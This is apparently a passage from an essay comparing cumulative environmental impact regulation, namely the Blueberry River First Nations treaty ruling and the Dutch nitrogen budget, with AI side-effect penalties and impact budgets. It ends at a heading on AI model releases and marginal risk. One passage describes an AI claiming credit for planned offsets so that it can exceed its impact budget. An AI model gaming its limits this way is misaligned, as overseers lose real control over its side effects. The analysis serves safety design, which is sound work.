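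The treaty dates from 1899, and Blueberry's ancestors joined it in 1900. It protects their right to hunt, trap and fish throughout the territory, except on land that the government has "taken up" for settlement, mining, lumbering, trading or other purposes. The government's negotiators also promised that people would be as free to hunt and fish after the treaty as if they had never entered into it. That promise works like a fixed inaction baseline, because it compares the present with a world in which nobody signed. The exception lets the government move away from that baseline one piece of land at a time, and the treaty doesn't specify how much land it can take up in total.

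### Half a hectare at a time

Blueberry's claim covered about 3.8 million hectares. By January 2016 the area had 19,974 oil and gas wells on record, some of them authorised but never drilled. Their sites took up 10,482 hectares, or about half a hectare per well and less than 0.3 percent of the land. The whole industrial footprint covered 13 percent of the land. It included roads, pipelines, power lines, farmland, logged areas and seismic lines, which are strips that companies clear to search for oil and gas.

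| Share of the claim area | January 2016 | September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Under the footprint itself | 13% | – |
| Within 250 metres of a disturbance | 73% | 85% |
| Within 500 metres of a disturbance | 84% | 91% |

The two columns exaggerate the growth somewhat, because the later data also counted trails, recreation sites and communities.

The court accepted these wider margins because a clearing affects more land than it covers. Noise and dust spread into the forest, hunters arrive by road, and wolves travel faster along cleared lines. Federal scientists use a margin of 500 metres for caribou, and the province's own guidance treats good moose habitat within a kilometre of a gravel or paved road as disturbed.

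Geometry explains how 13 percent can become 73 percent. A round well site of half a hectare has a radius of about 40 metres. With a 250-metre margin, it affects about 26 hectares, or roughly 50 times its own area. Roads spread the effect even more efficiently. Parallel roads 500 metres apart would put every point within 250 metres of a road, using only 2 kilometres of road per square kilometre. The claim area averaged 4.79 kilometres of roads, pipelines, power lines and seismic lines per square kilometre.

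The share of land near a disturbance is a good warning sign, but it is a poor way to track cumulative damage. The first well in untouched forest adds 27 hectares to the disturbed area, while a second well beside it adds almost nothing. Once 91 percent of the land counts as disturbed, the share can rise by at most 9 percentage points, however many more wells companies drill. Relative reachability had the same weakness in the example of the room with a hundred vases, where breaking the tenth vase hardly changed the penalty.

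The result also depends on the size of the units measured. An expert for Blueberry divided the land into squares 5 kilometres wide and found at least one well, pipeline or seismic line in 91 percent of them. The province's expert used smaller squares and got 56 percent, and agreed in court that both figures were correct.

The choice of denominator mattered just as much. The province said that logging had affected only 11 percent of the core of the territory in 40 years, but it had divided by an area that included lakes, rivers and mountain tops. The court put the share affected by logging, roads, or oil and gas at between 50 and 75 percent. The court counted more kinds of damage than the province did, so the denominator explains only part of the gap.

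### A breach that no single permit caused

The province's main defence was that most disturbances leave people free to hunt. A hunter can still walk through a clearcut, and selling the rights to gas deep underground changes nothing on the surface. Blueberry's members still hunted, fished and trapped, and only seven of them had testified about it. The province argued that it would break the treaty only if it took up so much land that no meaningful rights remained.

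The court agreed that a minor disturbance might not affect anyone's rights. It asked instead whether the territory still contained enough suitable land for Blueberry's members to hunt, fish and trap as part of their way of life. They only had to show that their ability to exercise these rights had significantly and meaningfully diminished, even if they still hunted, fished and trapped.

Moose and caribou had declined, probably or largely because of industrial disturbance. Members described creeks they no longer drank from and a family trapline that loggers had almost entirely cleared. On some industrial roads, monitors turned away elders who had no radio to report their position, and some never went back. From this evidence, the court concluded that "the tipping point has been reached".

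A breach of this kind can occur without any single permit being at fault. Suppose a promise requires at least 40 of 100 hectares of forest to remain standing, and an authority issues 61 permits to clear one hectare each. Together the permits break the promise, though any one of them would have been harmless without the other 60. Blaming the last permit would be arbitrary, because in a different order it would have been one of the acceptable ones. The court did not have to decide which permit was at fault, because a single party, the province, was responsible for authorising the development.

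The judgment therefore found that the province had taken up too much land and had allowed the damage to build up without an effective way to assess and manage the total. The second fault mattered because the province had known of the problem for at least a decade. Blueberry's lawyer Giltrow (2022), in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation*, says the province had been warned for more than 20 years.

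The court found that the province had passed the limit, but didn't say where the limit was or how many hectares Blueberry needs. It described the question as more than a mathematical exercise. The finding was enough to decide the case, but an official reviewing the next application would have no number to check it against. The court declared that the province could no longer authorise activities that unjustifiably infringed the treaty rights. It suspended that declaration for six months and told both sides to negotiate enforceable ways to manage the cumulative impact of development.

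A community that challenges a single approval may fail even when the combined effects of many approvals are severe. Bennett Jones' *No Standing Without Specifics* (2026) describes a case in neighbouring Alberta, where Fort McMurray 468 First Nation sought to appeal approvals for an oilfield waste facility. In June 2026 the Alberta Court of Appeal upheld the regulator's decision that the First Nation had no standing to appeal. Evidence of cumulative effects could not replace evidence that the facility itself would directly harm the community. The alternative is to challenge the cumulative effects, which is slow. The Blueberry trial ran from May 2019 to November 2020, and development continued during that time.

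### Two agencies and an alarm with no effect

The two main oil and gas authorities in the territory were the Ministry of Energy and Mines, which sold underground rights, and the Oil and Gas Commission, which issued permits for work on the surface. In 2015 ministry officials told Blueberry that a sale could not infringe its treaty rights, because it didn't authorise any activity. They said the Commission would consult Blueberry when a company applied for a permit. But a Commission official testified that a sale was a signal from the government that the area was a candidate for development. Each agency assumed that the other had dealt with the treaty or would do so, and the court compared Blueberry's position to *Catch-22*.

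The permit process also allowed segmentation. A company could apply for one well and mention that others might follow. The Commission consulted Blueberry fully about the first well, then sent it the later applications for information only. In 2016 a company applied to clear land for a well site, a road and a pit for digging out earth, but it also planned to build a gas processing plant there. The Commission consulted Blueberry only about the clearing. Blueberry's lands director, Norma Pyle, objected that the Commission could later use the cleared ground to justify the plant. Measured from that moving baseline, the plant would add much less damage than it would in a standing forest.

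Blueberry's lands office had three employees to answer these applications. One weekly list from December 2016 contained 45 active applications for just the zone nearest the community, and the Commission normally wanted answers within five working days.

The Commission did have a tool for tracking total disturbance, called Area Based Analysis. It added the disturbance from a proposed project to the existing disturbance and compared the result with a threshold. For old forest, the threshold was 17 percent of the land. But the tool averaged old forest over a region of about 8 million hectares, more than twice the size of Blueberry's claim. Companies could have cut down every old tree in the claim area without crossing the threshold. In one river basin where old forest covered only about 1 percent of the land, the tool reported the condition of old forest as normal.

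Even a better measurement wouldn't have blocked any permits, because when a total crossed a threshold, the company and the Commission had to collect more information and carry out further reviews, but the Commission could still issue the permit. The equivalent in an AI system would be a running total that only triggers a longer report when the AI exceeds its budget.

The province's Forest Practices Board, a public watchdog, had already described the problem in 2011. It found that officials studied cumulative effects only for major projects such as mines and pipelines, and had no duty to do so for the many minor activities they authorised. The Board thought cumulative effects could be calculated, but there was "no one to tell" because no official made decisions about the total. In 2015 the Auditor General, another public watchdog, found that the forestry ministry was not effectively considering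 cumulative effects in its decisions.

The province adopted a framework for assessing cumulative effects in 2016, starting with forest biodiversity, water ecosystems, moose and grizzly bears. By the summer of 2020 it had completed only the assessment for grizzly bears. The official who had developed the framework told a lawyer that it had not set any thresholds for acceptable change by 2014, and that it never does.

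### Cumulative effects assessment step by step

The general method is simple enough to set out in five steps.

1. Choose what to protect, such as a caribou herd, a river or old forest.
2. Set limits in space and time that suit it. A herd needs an area as large as its range, and a slow-growing forest needs a period of many decades.
3. Fix a baseline, which is the condition to compare with.
4. Add the effects of past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them, to those of the proposed project.
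5. Compare the result with the most damage that the protected thing can tolerate.

As the American handbook advised, the method starts with the herd or forest rather than the project, so wells, roads and logged areas can all count towards one total.

Two assessments of old forest in Blueberry's territory show how much each choice matters. One is the Commission's tool, and the other is a 2019 study from a joint planning process between the province and seven First Nations. The Supreme Court of British Columbia preferred the 2019 study.

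| Step | Joint study | Commission's tool |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | forest over 140 years old, and how much of it is far from disturbance | old forest |
| Area | each landscape unit | a region of about 8 million hectares |
| Baseline | natural range of 17–33% | the same range |
| Actions counted | industrial disturbance, with margins of up to 250 metres | industrial disturbance and the proposed project, with no margins |
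| Tolerable level | natural range used for comparison | 17%, the bottom of the range |
| Result | 9% in the Blueberry unit, almost none of it over 250 metres from a disturbance | "normal" |

Both started from the same estimate of what nature would have produced. Almost all of the difference comes from the size of the area, because forest hundreds of kilometres away can offset a bare valley in an average, but it doesn't help the moose that live in that valley.

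The fifth step is usually the hardest, because scientists have to know how much damage is too much. Caribou are a rare case with a published threshold. Environment Canada advises keeping at least 65 percent of a herd's range undisturbed, which gives the herd a 60 percent chance of sustaining itself. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 found that 79 to 93 percent of one herd's range within the claim area was already disturbed. Those reports used a 250-metre margin around each disturbance, and the disturbed share would be even higher with the 500-metre margin used for the federal threshold.

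A tolerable level is also partly a political choice. A 60 percent chance of survival leaves a 40 percent chance of failure, and the province chose a weaker limit. Its 2011 caribou plan allowed disturbance of up to 61 percent, compared with 35 percent under the federal advice. The province acknowledged in the plan that halting all development would cut the herd's risk of dying out within 50 years to 2.8 percent, but rejected this option because of the revenue from oil and gas.

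### Damaged land as the starting point

Researchers have documented similar weaknesses elsewhere. Most of the American assessments sampled from 1992 didn't mention cumulative effects. Cooper and Sheate (2002), in *Cumulative Effects Assessment*, examined 50 British impact statements and found the term in only about half of them. Both samples are old, and counting mentions can overstate how many documents analysed cumulative effects, since a document can use the term without analysing anything.

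Duinker and Greig (2006) reviewed Canadian practice in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*. They argued that reviews of single projects aim to get the project approved, while a cumulative assessment should aim to keep the affected resource healthy. They also criticised the lack of knowledge about ecological thresholds and the poor treatment of likely future projects. They concluded that continuing this practice might do more harm than good. British Columbia's experience supports their criticism about thresholds. The Commission's tool illustrates the danger, because officials kept referring Blueberry to the tool as the answer to its concerns.

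An assessment that is otherwise sound can still fail if it uses the wrong baseline. Suppose old forest naturally covers 25 hectares out of every 100, logging has reduced it to 9, and a new permit would remove another 0.1. The permit would remove about 1 percent of today's old forest but bring the total loss from the natural level to 64 percent. An assessor who uses the current forest as the baseline each time will find about the same small loss for the next permit and the one after it.

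McCold and Saulsbury (1996), in *Including Past and Present Impacts in Cumulative Impact Assessments*, objected to using the present as a baseline for this reason and proposed the time when the resource was most abundant. That baseline counts past damage, but good records may not go back that far, and the most abundant year may have been unusual. A natural range, such as the 17 to 33 percent for old forest, avoids relying on a single year, though someone still has to reconstruct it.

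People's memories can also move the baseline. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). Each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with lower stocks and treats those as normal, so no single generation sees the whole decline.

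The Blueberry trial offered something close to an example. Jerry Davis, a member, testified at length about how industry had destroyed the land he once knew. The province pointed out that he and Kayden Pyle, a younger member, had each shot their first moose at around the same age and in roughly the same area, more than 55 years apart, which might suggest that little had changed. Testimony like Davis's can supply an earlier baseline where official records are missing, although memory is less precise than a survey.

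Assessments also miss whatever nobody submits for review. *Lots of Loss with Little Scrutiny* (Ward et al., 2019) estimates that people in Australia cleared 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat for threatened species between 2000 and 2017. Landowners and developers referred less than 7 percent of it to the federal government for assessment, so even a perfect assessment of every referred project would have left out most of the clearing. The total includes land where the species might live as well as land where they certainly do, so it doesn't measure breaches of the law.

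Referral doesn't guarantee much protection either. *How to Send a Finch Extinct* (Reside et al., 2019) examines the southern black-throated finch, an endangered Queensland bird that has disappeared from most of its former range. Since 2000, developers had referred more than 700 projects that overlapped the finch's potential habitat, and Australia's federal government had refused one. Many of the projects may have posed little danger to the finch, so the ratio may exaggerate how lenient the government was. But refusing so few projects cannot do much to limit the total damage, and a government that judges each project by its own share of that damage will seldom find a reason to refuse.

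### What project review does well

Reviewing a single project has the advantage that one company is responsible for any problems found. The company can move a road away from a stream, work outside the moose calving season or pay for restoration. Petronas, the largest holder of oil and gas rights in the claim area, increased its 2019 restoration budget after Blueberry raised concerns about its plans. No one company is responsible for the combined effect of all the projects, so concerns about it cannot be resolved in the same way.

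It would also be unfair to expect one applicant to solve a regional problem. A company that wants to drill a well doesn't know what its competitors or the forestry companies will apply to do next year, and it can't stop them. British Columbia told the court that joint planning among several parties was the best way to settle such questions. Duinker and Greig also favoured regional assessment, so critics and defenders of project review partly agree.

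They disagree about what should happen until the regional plan exists. British Columbia kept issuing permits while it worked on one, and the court criticised the province for persistent delay. Regional planning resolves the objection to project review only if the officials who issue permits must follow the plan's limits.

### A limit of 750 hectares a year

Blueberry and the province reached an agreement in January 2023 that sets such a limit. Companies may add at most 750 hectares of new oil and gas disturbance a year in the claim area. According to the law firm Fasken (2023), the agreement also sets up a 200-million-dollar restoration fund and protects high-value areas. These areas cover about 650,000 hectares. A separate measure reduces the permitted timber harvest around Fort St. John by about 15 percent.

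The cap has legal force through the Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023), which provides for caps on the length of roads and similar features as well as on area. A presentation for companies by the BC Energy Regulator, which has replaced the Oil and Gas Commission, explains how the yearly allowance works:

| Part of the claim area | Hectares a year |
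|---|---|
| Area 1 | 200 |
| Area A | 200, unless two First Nations agree otherwise |
| The rest | 350 |

Within each part, companies that hold more than 2 percent of the oil and gas rights share half of the allowance in proportion to their holdings. The regulator distributes the other half at its discretion. It counts a disturbance when it issues the permit, even if construction starts much later. At the trial, the province had objected to Blueberry's data partly because they included approved but unbuilt projects. Counting projects when they are permitted is safer for a budget, because otherwise the regulator could issue permits for far more than 750 hectares before anyone noticed.

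This is an impact budget in the sense used for AI, except that it renews every year, while Turner's covers an epoch of perhaps 100 years. The agreement therefore limits the rate of new damage but not the total. It allows 7,500 hectares over ten years and 75,000 over a century, or about 2 percent of the claim area. Even the century figure is small compared with the existing footprint of nearly 500,000 hectares.

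Because cleared land can recover, a yearly limit on clearing could also limit the total area disturbed at any one time. The province considers cleared lines restored after 35 years on higher ground and after at least 100 years on wet lowland. If companies cleared 750 hectares every year, the newly disturbed land would level off at 26,250 hectares with a recovery time of 35 years, or at 75,000 hectares with a recovery time of 100 years. Roads and wells don't recover while they remain in use, so the actual total would depend on how quickly companies close and restore their sites.

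Location matters as much as area. If companies used the full 750 hectares for isolated sites of half a hectare, the land within 250 metres of them would total about 38,000 hectares, or 1 percent of the claim area each year. If they built beside existing wells and roads, hardly any additional land would be affected. The high-value areas and the separate allowances for each part of the territory are therefore important to the limit. The old forest threshold failed because companies could concentrate their clearing in one place.

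The regulator's presentation lists exceptions to the cap for restoration and development plans with other First Nations under the same treaty, plans for certain high-value areas and watersheds, and Blueberry itself. These exceptions are reasonable because other communities have treaty rights in the same region and Blueberry may want development of its own. But the 750-hectare cap limits the total only if the exceptions have firm limits too. The presentation describes the cap as an immediate tool that allows development to proceed while the parties build a more comprehensive system.

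The agreement provides for annual reviews and a formal review after three years, according to the law firm Cassels, so the first formal review was due in 2026. In July 2026, Blueberry unveiled a commercial orchard of native plants that it says could help restore thousands of industrial sites (The Canadian Press, 2026). Earlier restoration often used non-native clover and grass, which Blueberry regards as invasive, so a local supply of native plants removes a practical obstacle to restoring the land.

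An orchard does not show that the cap has worked. Testing that would require knowing how many hectares were permitted each year, including those under the exceptions, and how many were restored. Even if the regulator has stayed within 750 hectares every year, moose and caribou may continue to decline for decades because of clearings that companies made before 2023. Because the cap limits only new disturbance, finding out whether it protects the treaty right to hunt would also require counting the animals and measuring the usable land.

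## The Dutch nitrogen budget and its collapse in court

British Columbia's cap limits how much land companies may newly disturb each year. In 2015 the Netherlands introduced a more detailed budget, which limited how much extra nitrogen new activities could deposit on each hectare of protected nature. Each permit used up part of the budget, and software kept the running total. The country's highest administrative court struck the system down in 2019, largely because officials could allocate room in the budget that they only expected to gain later.

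### Nitrogen on poor soils

Manure and fertiliser release ammonia, and cars and building machinery release nitrogen oxides. The wind carries both, and some of the nitrogen lands on heaths, dunes and bogs, where many plants are adapted to poor soil. The extra nitrogen makes the soil more acidic and fertilises grasses that crowd these plants out.

Each type of habitat has a critical deposition value, the yearly amount of nitrogen above which it risks damage. Regulators measure deposits in mol per hectare per year, and 1 mol of nitrogen weighs 14 grams. A single source usually adds very little, and the problem is the background level that many sources produce together. Livestock is the largest source in the country. According to the European Court of Justice's *Coöperatie Mobilisation for the Environment e.a.* (2018), 118 of the 162 Dutch sites in Natura 2000, the European network of protected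 areas, received too much nitrogen.

The European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 protects these sites. If a plan or project could significantly affect a site, "individually or in combination with other plans or projects", the authorities must assess it first. They may approve it only once they are certain it will not harm the site. This test is much stricter than the directive in the Irish case, which requires only a study. The Habitats Directive allows an exception for projects of overriding public interest that have no alternative, but the government must then compensate for the damage.

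The Netherlands has many farms near bogs already overloaded with nitrogen, which makes the "in combination" requirement hard to meet one permit at a time. The Dutch government therefore tried to assess all the deposits together.

### The programme of 2015

The programme, known by its Dutch initials, PAS, took effect on 1 July 2015 and was meant to run for six years. The Council of State (Raad van State), whose judicial branch is the highest administrative court, describes how the programme worked in *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019).

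Officials estimated how far nitrogen deposits would fall under existing policies and new rules on barns, manure and animal feed. They calculated that the new rules would cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotons a year by 2020, but counted on only 6.4 to be safe. The programme then made half of the fall in deposits from the new rules available for new activities, along with part of the fall from existing policies. A single assessment for each site concluded that nature there could bear the resulting deposits, provided that the authorities also did restoration work such as raising water levels.

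After that, a farmer who wanted to expand did not need a separate nitrogen study. The province calculated the farm's deposit with a program called AERIUS, checked that enough room was left on the affected hectares and deducted the increase. Small deposits needed no permit.

| Deposit on a protected habitat | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 mol | nothing |
| 0.05 to 1 mol | notify the authorities in some cases, including new or expanding farms |
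| Over 1 mol | obtain a permit, which drew on the available room if deposits would rise |

The designers had anticipated several of the problems described earlier. They set aside room for the exempt deposits. If 5 percent or less of that reserve remained on any hectare of a site, the exemption threshold for that site fell from 1 mol to 0.05 mol. A farm could not stay under the threshold by expanding in stages, because its projects counted together throughout the programme. Provinces could hand out at most 60 percent of the general room for permits in the first three years. Officials would check progress every year and could add measures or reduce the room if deposits fell too slowly.

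### Room handed out before the fall

An example with invented numbers shows what could go wrong. Suppose a bog can tolerate 500 mol of nitrogen a year and receives 1,500. The programme expects deposits to fall by 10 mol each year for six years, 60 in total, and makes half of that reduction available for permits. The province issues permits for 18 mol on the first day and for the other 12 after three years, and the farms expand as soon as they receive them.

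| Point in time | Fall arrives as planned | Only a third of it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| First permits in use | 1,518 | 1,518 |
| After three years | 1,488 | 1,508 |
| Second permits in use | 1,500 | 1,520 |
| After six years | 1,470 | 1,510 |

Even when everything goes to plan, the bog gets more nitrogen at first. If the measures fall short, it ends up worse off than it started, and the permits stay in force because they were in principle valid indefinitely.

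The size of the budget is a separate problem. The programme based it on the expected fall in deposition rather than on how much more nitrogen the bog could take without harm. The bog in this example is already above its critical value, and after six successful years it still receives almost three times that amount. The government accepted this because it aimed only to prevent further deterioration in the first six years and left some improvements for later periods.

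An environmental group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged six farm permits near two peat bogs in the south of the country. It called the PAS a programme on credit. One permit was for a poultry farm whose nitrogen deposit of up to 2.18 mol predated the programme, so it counted as background. The other five allowed increases. Their maximum additions to one of the bogs totalled 4.55 mol, or about 64 grams, of nitrogen per hectare per year if all the peaks fell on the same hectare.

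The province replied that the expected reductions were based on the best available science and included wide margins. It acknowledged that emissions might rise temporarily, but said that a larger fall would follow in the same place before the programme ended.

### Two rulings against credit in advance

The Council of State referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled on 7 November 2018. The court did not object to a budget as such, and said that one assessment of all the deposits was better suited to judging their combined effects than separate ones. But the assessment had to meet the same standard as one for a single project, leaving no reasonable scientific doubt that the sites would be unharmed.

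The programme's credit for future reductions did not meet this standard. Under the judgment, as quoted in English in Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case*, an assessment may not count measures whose expected benefits "are not certain at the time of that assessment". The court also ruled that an assessment may not count the benefits of measures the directive already required to conserve the sites, so a government that has to restore a bog anyway cannot use the restoration to justify more pollution.

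On 29 May 2019 the Council of State applied this to the programme and found that its assessment failed. Some of the measures had not been in force when officials made the assessment, and nobody could predict their effect on a particular hectare with enough certainty. After the assessment, agricultural emissions rose by 3.3 kilotons in 2016, and by March 2018, almost halfway through the programme, the authorities had finished only about 30 percent of the simpler restoration measures.

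Yearly monitoring was not enough to make the programme lawful, because it would reveal a shortfall only after farms had used their permits. The Council of State read the European rulings as requiring a reduction to take effect before the harm it is meant to offset. It was less strict about safeguards built into a project, such as a noise barrier. These need not exist at the time of the assessment, but their benefits must still be certain.

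The programme probably had weaker parts than its margins. Because it relied on less than half of the calculated fall in emissions and allocated half of that to new emissions, the national total could have fallen even if the new measures had achieved much less than officials expected. But a national margin doesn't protect a bog next to three expanding farms, or guarantee that the reduction comes before the new emissions.

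An AI that is allowed to offset its own impact could also use credit for offsets that haven't happened yet. Suppose it has a budget of 40 hectares and receives credit for trees it plans to plant. It could then clear 80 hectares by planning to replant 40, and the limit would depend on its own forecast. Griffin and colleagues' net penalty avoids this because it gives credit only after the AI has moved back towards the baseline. Turner's running total also avoids it, because it gives no credit for offsets.

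### What stopped in 2019

Provinces could no longer grant permits by referring to the programme, and had to decide again on the six farms. In *Voortgang Natura 2000* (2019), a letter to parliament, the agriculture ministry reported immediate and severe consequences for businesses and for plans for flood protection, infrastructure, housing and climate policy. Press reports commonly give a rough estimate of 18,000 delayed building and infrastructure projects.

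The ruling also ended the exemptions. Stibbe's *The impact of the Division's PAN decision*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the court declared the rules setting the thresholds non-binding. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beantwoording Statenvragen 3517 D66-GL-PvdD* (2019) adds that the exemptions for spreading manure and grazing cattle had lapsed. Farmers who had correctly notified the authorities of a small deposit were left without valid permission for their businesses. Seven years later, the government was still looking for a way to legalise many of these businesses.

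Another drawback of the ruling was that, without the programme, developers and authorities had to go back to assessing each project's nitrogen separately, which the European court considered less suited to combined effects. The budget was unsound, but it had at least included a record of how much of the nitrogen allowance people had used.

### Fifty-one exempt farms

The thresholds would have been a problem even if every promised reduction had been made on time. For example, a healthier bog that can bear 500 mol a year and receives 450 has room for 50 more.

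| Deposit from each exempt source | Number of sources that exceed the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 mol | 51 |
| 0.05 mol | 1,001 |
| 0.005 mol | 10,001 |

The programme's reserve would have caught the first case, because the exemption threshold fell as the reserve ran out. But the threshold never fell below 0.05 mol, so very small sources could still accumulate without limit. Officials accounted for them only through a forecast of general growth. Cars, boilers and building sites also emit nitrogen, and a single large source can deposit small amounts on many distant sites, so the number of sources in the last two rows is more realistic than it may seem for farms alone.

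The European Court of Justice allowed such exemptions only if a national court was satisfied that even deposits below the threshold could not harm the sites, alone or together. It had set a similar condition for Irish size thresholds. The Dutch exemptions relied on the same assessment as the permits, so they became invalid when that assessment was rejected.

Grazing and manuring were exempt in any amount and at any location, because officials had reasoned that deposits from them would not rise on average. The European court held that an average cannot guarantee that any particular site is safe, because the effect depends on how intensive the farming is, how close it is to the site and what else pollutes the site. It also held that grazing and manuring can count as projects under the Habitats Directive, so they could not avoid review as easily as Irish sheep farming had.

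### New emissions against old permits

After 2019, many companies relied on internal netting, which offset a new activity's emissions against those the same company already had permission for. If the new total was no higher than the old one, the project passed the initial screening and needed no nitrogen permit.

Comparing a farm's plans with its old permit could hide a real increase, because the permit is a fixed baseline but may allow more pollution than the farm was producing. Suppose a farm has permission to deposit 10 mol but deposits only 6, because some of its barns are empty or were never built. It then builds a new barn in their place, which brings its total deposit to 9 mol. That is 1 mol less than the permit allows, but the bog receives 3 mol more than before.

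On 18 December 2024 the Council of State ended netting at the screening stage. Companies may still use netting in a full assessment, but only if the reduction they offer goes beyond what the protected site needs anyway, a requirement called additionality. *Wat bezielt de malle Raad van State in het stikstofdrama?*, an opinion piece in Wynia's Week that calls the resulting system insane, gives the clearest short account of the ruling. In January 2026 the court extended the approach from individual projects to plans such as local zoning, as the agriculture ministry's *Problematiek rondom stikstof en PFAS* (2026) explains.

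In the example, the farm could no longer skip the assessment by pointing to its old permit. If the bog is overloaded, its recovery may also require cancelling the farm's unused 4 mol, in which case the farm can't use that amount as credit. This prevents people from counting the same reduction twice, once for nature and once for a new barn. The objection is that modernising also becomes harder. A farmer who wants to replace a dirty barn with a cleaner one now faces a full assessment, and may keep the dirty barn instead.

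### Deposits too small to attribute

Since the programme collapsed, the main political hope has been a higher threshold below which the calculation treats a deposit as zero. The existing threshold is very low. AERIUS rounds to hundredths of a mol, so anything under 0.005 mol (0.07 grams) per hectare per year is rounded to zero. In *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid* (2026), Chris Backes, a lawyer, and Arthur Petersen, a specialist in scientific models, point to long-standing doubts about whether AERIUS is fit for calculating such small contributions.

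Petersen had earlier concluded in an expert opinion that the model cannot reliably distinguish a deposit below 1 mol from zero, or trace it to one source. A minimum of 1 mol would be 200 times the present minimum. Femke Wiersma, then agriculture minister, argued in Pig Business' *Kabinet wil naar stikstofondergrens van 1 mol per hectare per jaar* that the model could not give reliable results below that level and that the country had to stop relying on a modelled reality. Others would set the minimum lower. Boomsma (2026), in the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s.*, cites broad scientific agreement that results below 0.5 mol are too uncertain to use.

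Uncertainty about each source doesn't make the total equally uncertain, though it does seem unfair to refuse someone a permit because of a number that may be pure noise. Suppose 100 farms each add an estimated 0.9 mol to a bog, and each estimate could easily be wrong by 1 mol in either direction, so any one farm's true figure could be close to zero. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the total is 90 mol with a typical error of about 10 mol. If the calculation counted contributions below 1 mol as zero, it would put the total at 0. The errors may not be independent, since a model can be wrong about every farm in the same way, but that is no reason to expect the true total to be zero.

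A minimum in the calculation also differs legally from the thresholds of 2015. The thresholds exempted deposits with a known effect, so the government had to prove that the exempt deposits were harmless in combination. Supporters of the minimum say that deposits below it have no demonstrable effect to assess. The two rules could still allow the same deposits on the bog.

The government asked the Council of State's advisory branch whether it could introduce a minimum of 1 mol, and whether this minimum could apply in full assessments as well as in screening (Raad van State (2025)). According to VBK's *Introductie rekenkundige ondergrens stikstofdepositie kwetsbaar volgens Raad van State*, the advisers answered in May 2025 that there was a considerable risk that judges would reject decisions based on the minimum, and they urgently wanted substantial restoration of nature.

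The EIB, a research institute for the construction industry, criticized this advice in *Advies Raad van State over ondergrens stikstof inconsistent en onvolledig* (2025). It argued that requiring large cuts in emissions first would block an important solution for housing without benefiting nature. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, argued against the exemption in a debate, saying it would increase deposits around vulnerable sites and make permits even harder to get for everyone above 1 mol. Both could be right about different projects. The temporary emissions from building a few houses hardly matter, but a general exemption also covers permanent sources, which raise the background level that larger applicants then have to deal with.

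*Rekenkundige ondergrens stikstofberekeningen* (2026), a legal note, discusses a further question that the minimum raises about netting. If nobody can attribute an increase of 0.8 mol to a new barn, it is hard to see how anyone could attribute a reduction of 0.8 mol to a barn that closes. A calculation that ignored small increases but gave credit for small reductions would show deposits falling while they rose.

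In November 2026 the government announced that it wanted to introduce the minimum on 1 July 2027. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), the new emission targets and the measures to meet them must first be final, and there must be binding rules for the zones around vulnerable nature and for preventing unwanted regional increases in deposits. *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026), in the farming newspaper Nieuwe Oogst, describes three hard conditions that the government must meet in time.

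These conditions make the proposal much easier to defend. A regulator can reasonably ignore sources that are too small to measure if something else limits their total, such as a cap on regional emissions. An AI's designer could do the same by leaving tiny side effects out of the penalty for each action and regularly measuring the state of the world as a whole. But the separate limit has to be in force before the exemption starts, or the exemption would repeat the mistake of 2015.

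### When the budget starts overdrawn

Most budgets divide up remaining capacity, but the 118 overloaded sites had none, so better accounting would not have created room there. The European Court of Justice observed that where a habitat is already in poor condition, the scope for approving activities that could harm it further is necessarily limited.

The forest example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a forest can survive the loss of 40 of its 100 hectares, and people have already cleared 50. If a designer gives an AI a fresh budget of 40 hectares, the total cleared can reach 90. If the budget instead covers all clearing of the forest, whoever does it, the balance is −10, and the AI may not clear anything until at least ten hectares have grown back. Someone still has to restore those ten hectares, and an AI designed only to limit its own impact has no reason to do so.

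In the Netherlands, stopping new permits also leaves the existing nitrogen deposits in place. On 22 January 2025, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the state had breached the Habitats Directive by failing to stop protected habitats from deteriorating. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Habitats Directive as a Tool for Systemic Biodiversity Litigation* (2025), the court also faulted the state's nitrogen targets for not prioritizing the most vulnerable habitats.

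The plan of November 2026 tries to reduce the debt. It would replace the current legal targets, which are based on critical deposition values, with 2035 emission targets for agriculture, industry and transport. Rijksoverheid says that the old targets kept moving, whereas sectors can control their own emissions. A limit in kilotons is easier to enforce, but it doesn't determine where the nitrogen lands, so the plan relies on the zones for that. More than 9 billion euros is available to help farmers there change their methods, move or stop. The government will first measure progress in early 2028 and says it will intervene if the country is off course. Nieuws.nl's *Landsadvocaat* (2026) reported that the state's lawyers had advised in September that the measures offered a prospect of new permits.

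The hardest question is whether the state may cut nitrogen emissions that it has already permitted. Valentijn Wösten, who represented the environmental groups in the European case, argues in *27 oktober 10 uur, rechtszitting Raad van State* (2026) that the authorities have issued far too many permits, especially for livestock, and that nature cannot recover unless they cut some of them. The agriculture minister opposed this in an appeal over the nature permit for Schiphol airport, which the Council of State was due to hear on 27 October 2026. Permit holders have invested because they had those permits, so cutting them would be costly and, to many, unfair. But if existing permits cannot be cut, the whole reduction has to come from voluntary closures, cleaner technology and people who have not yet received a permit.

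## AI model releases compared with models already available

AI developers have no shared budget for the risks their models create, whereas Dutch provinces shared one record of how much nitrogen new activities could deposit. Each company decides for itself whether to release a model, often considering marginal risk, the risk that the model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes the models already available, every release shifts it, so risk can build up gradually even if no developer exceeds its own limit.

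### With or without existing AI

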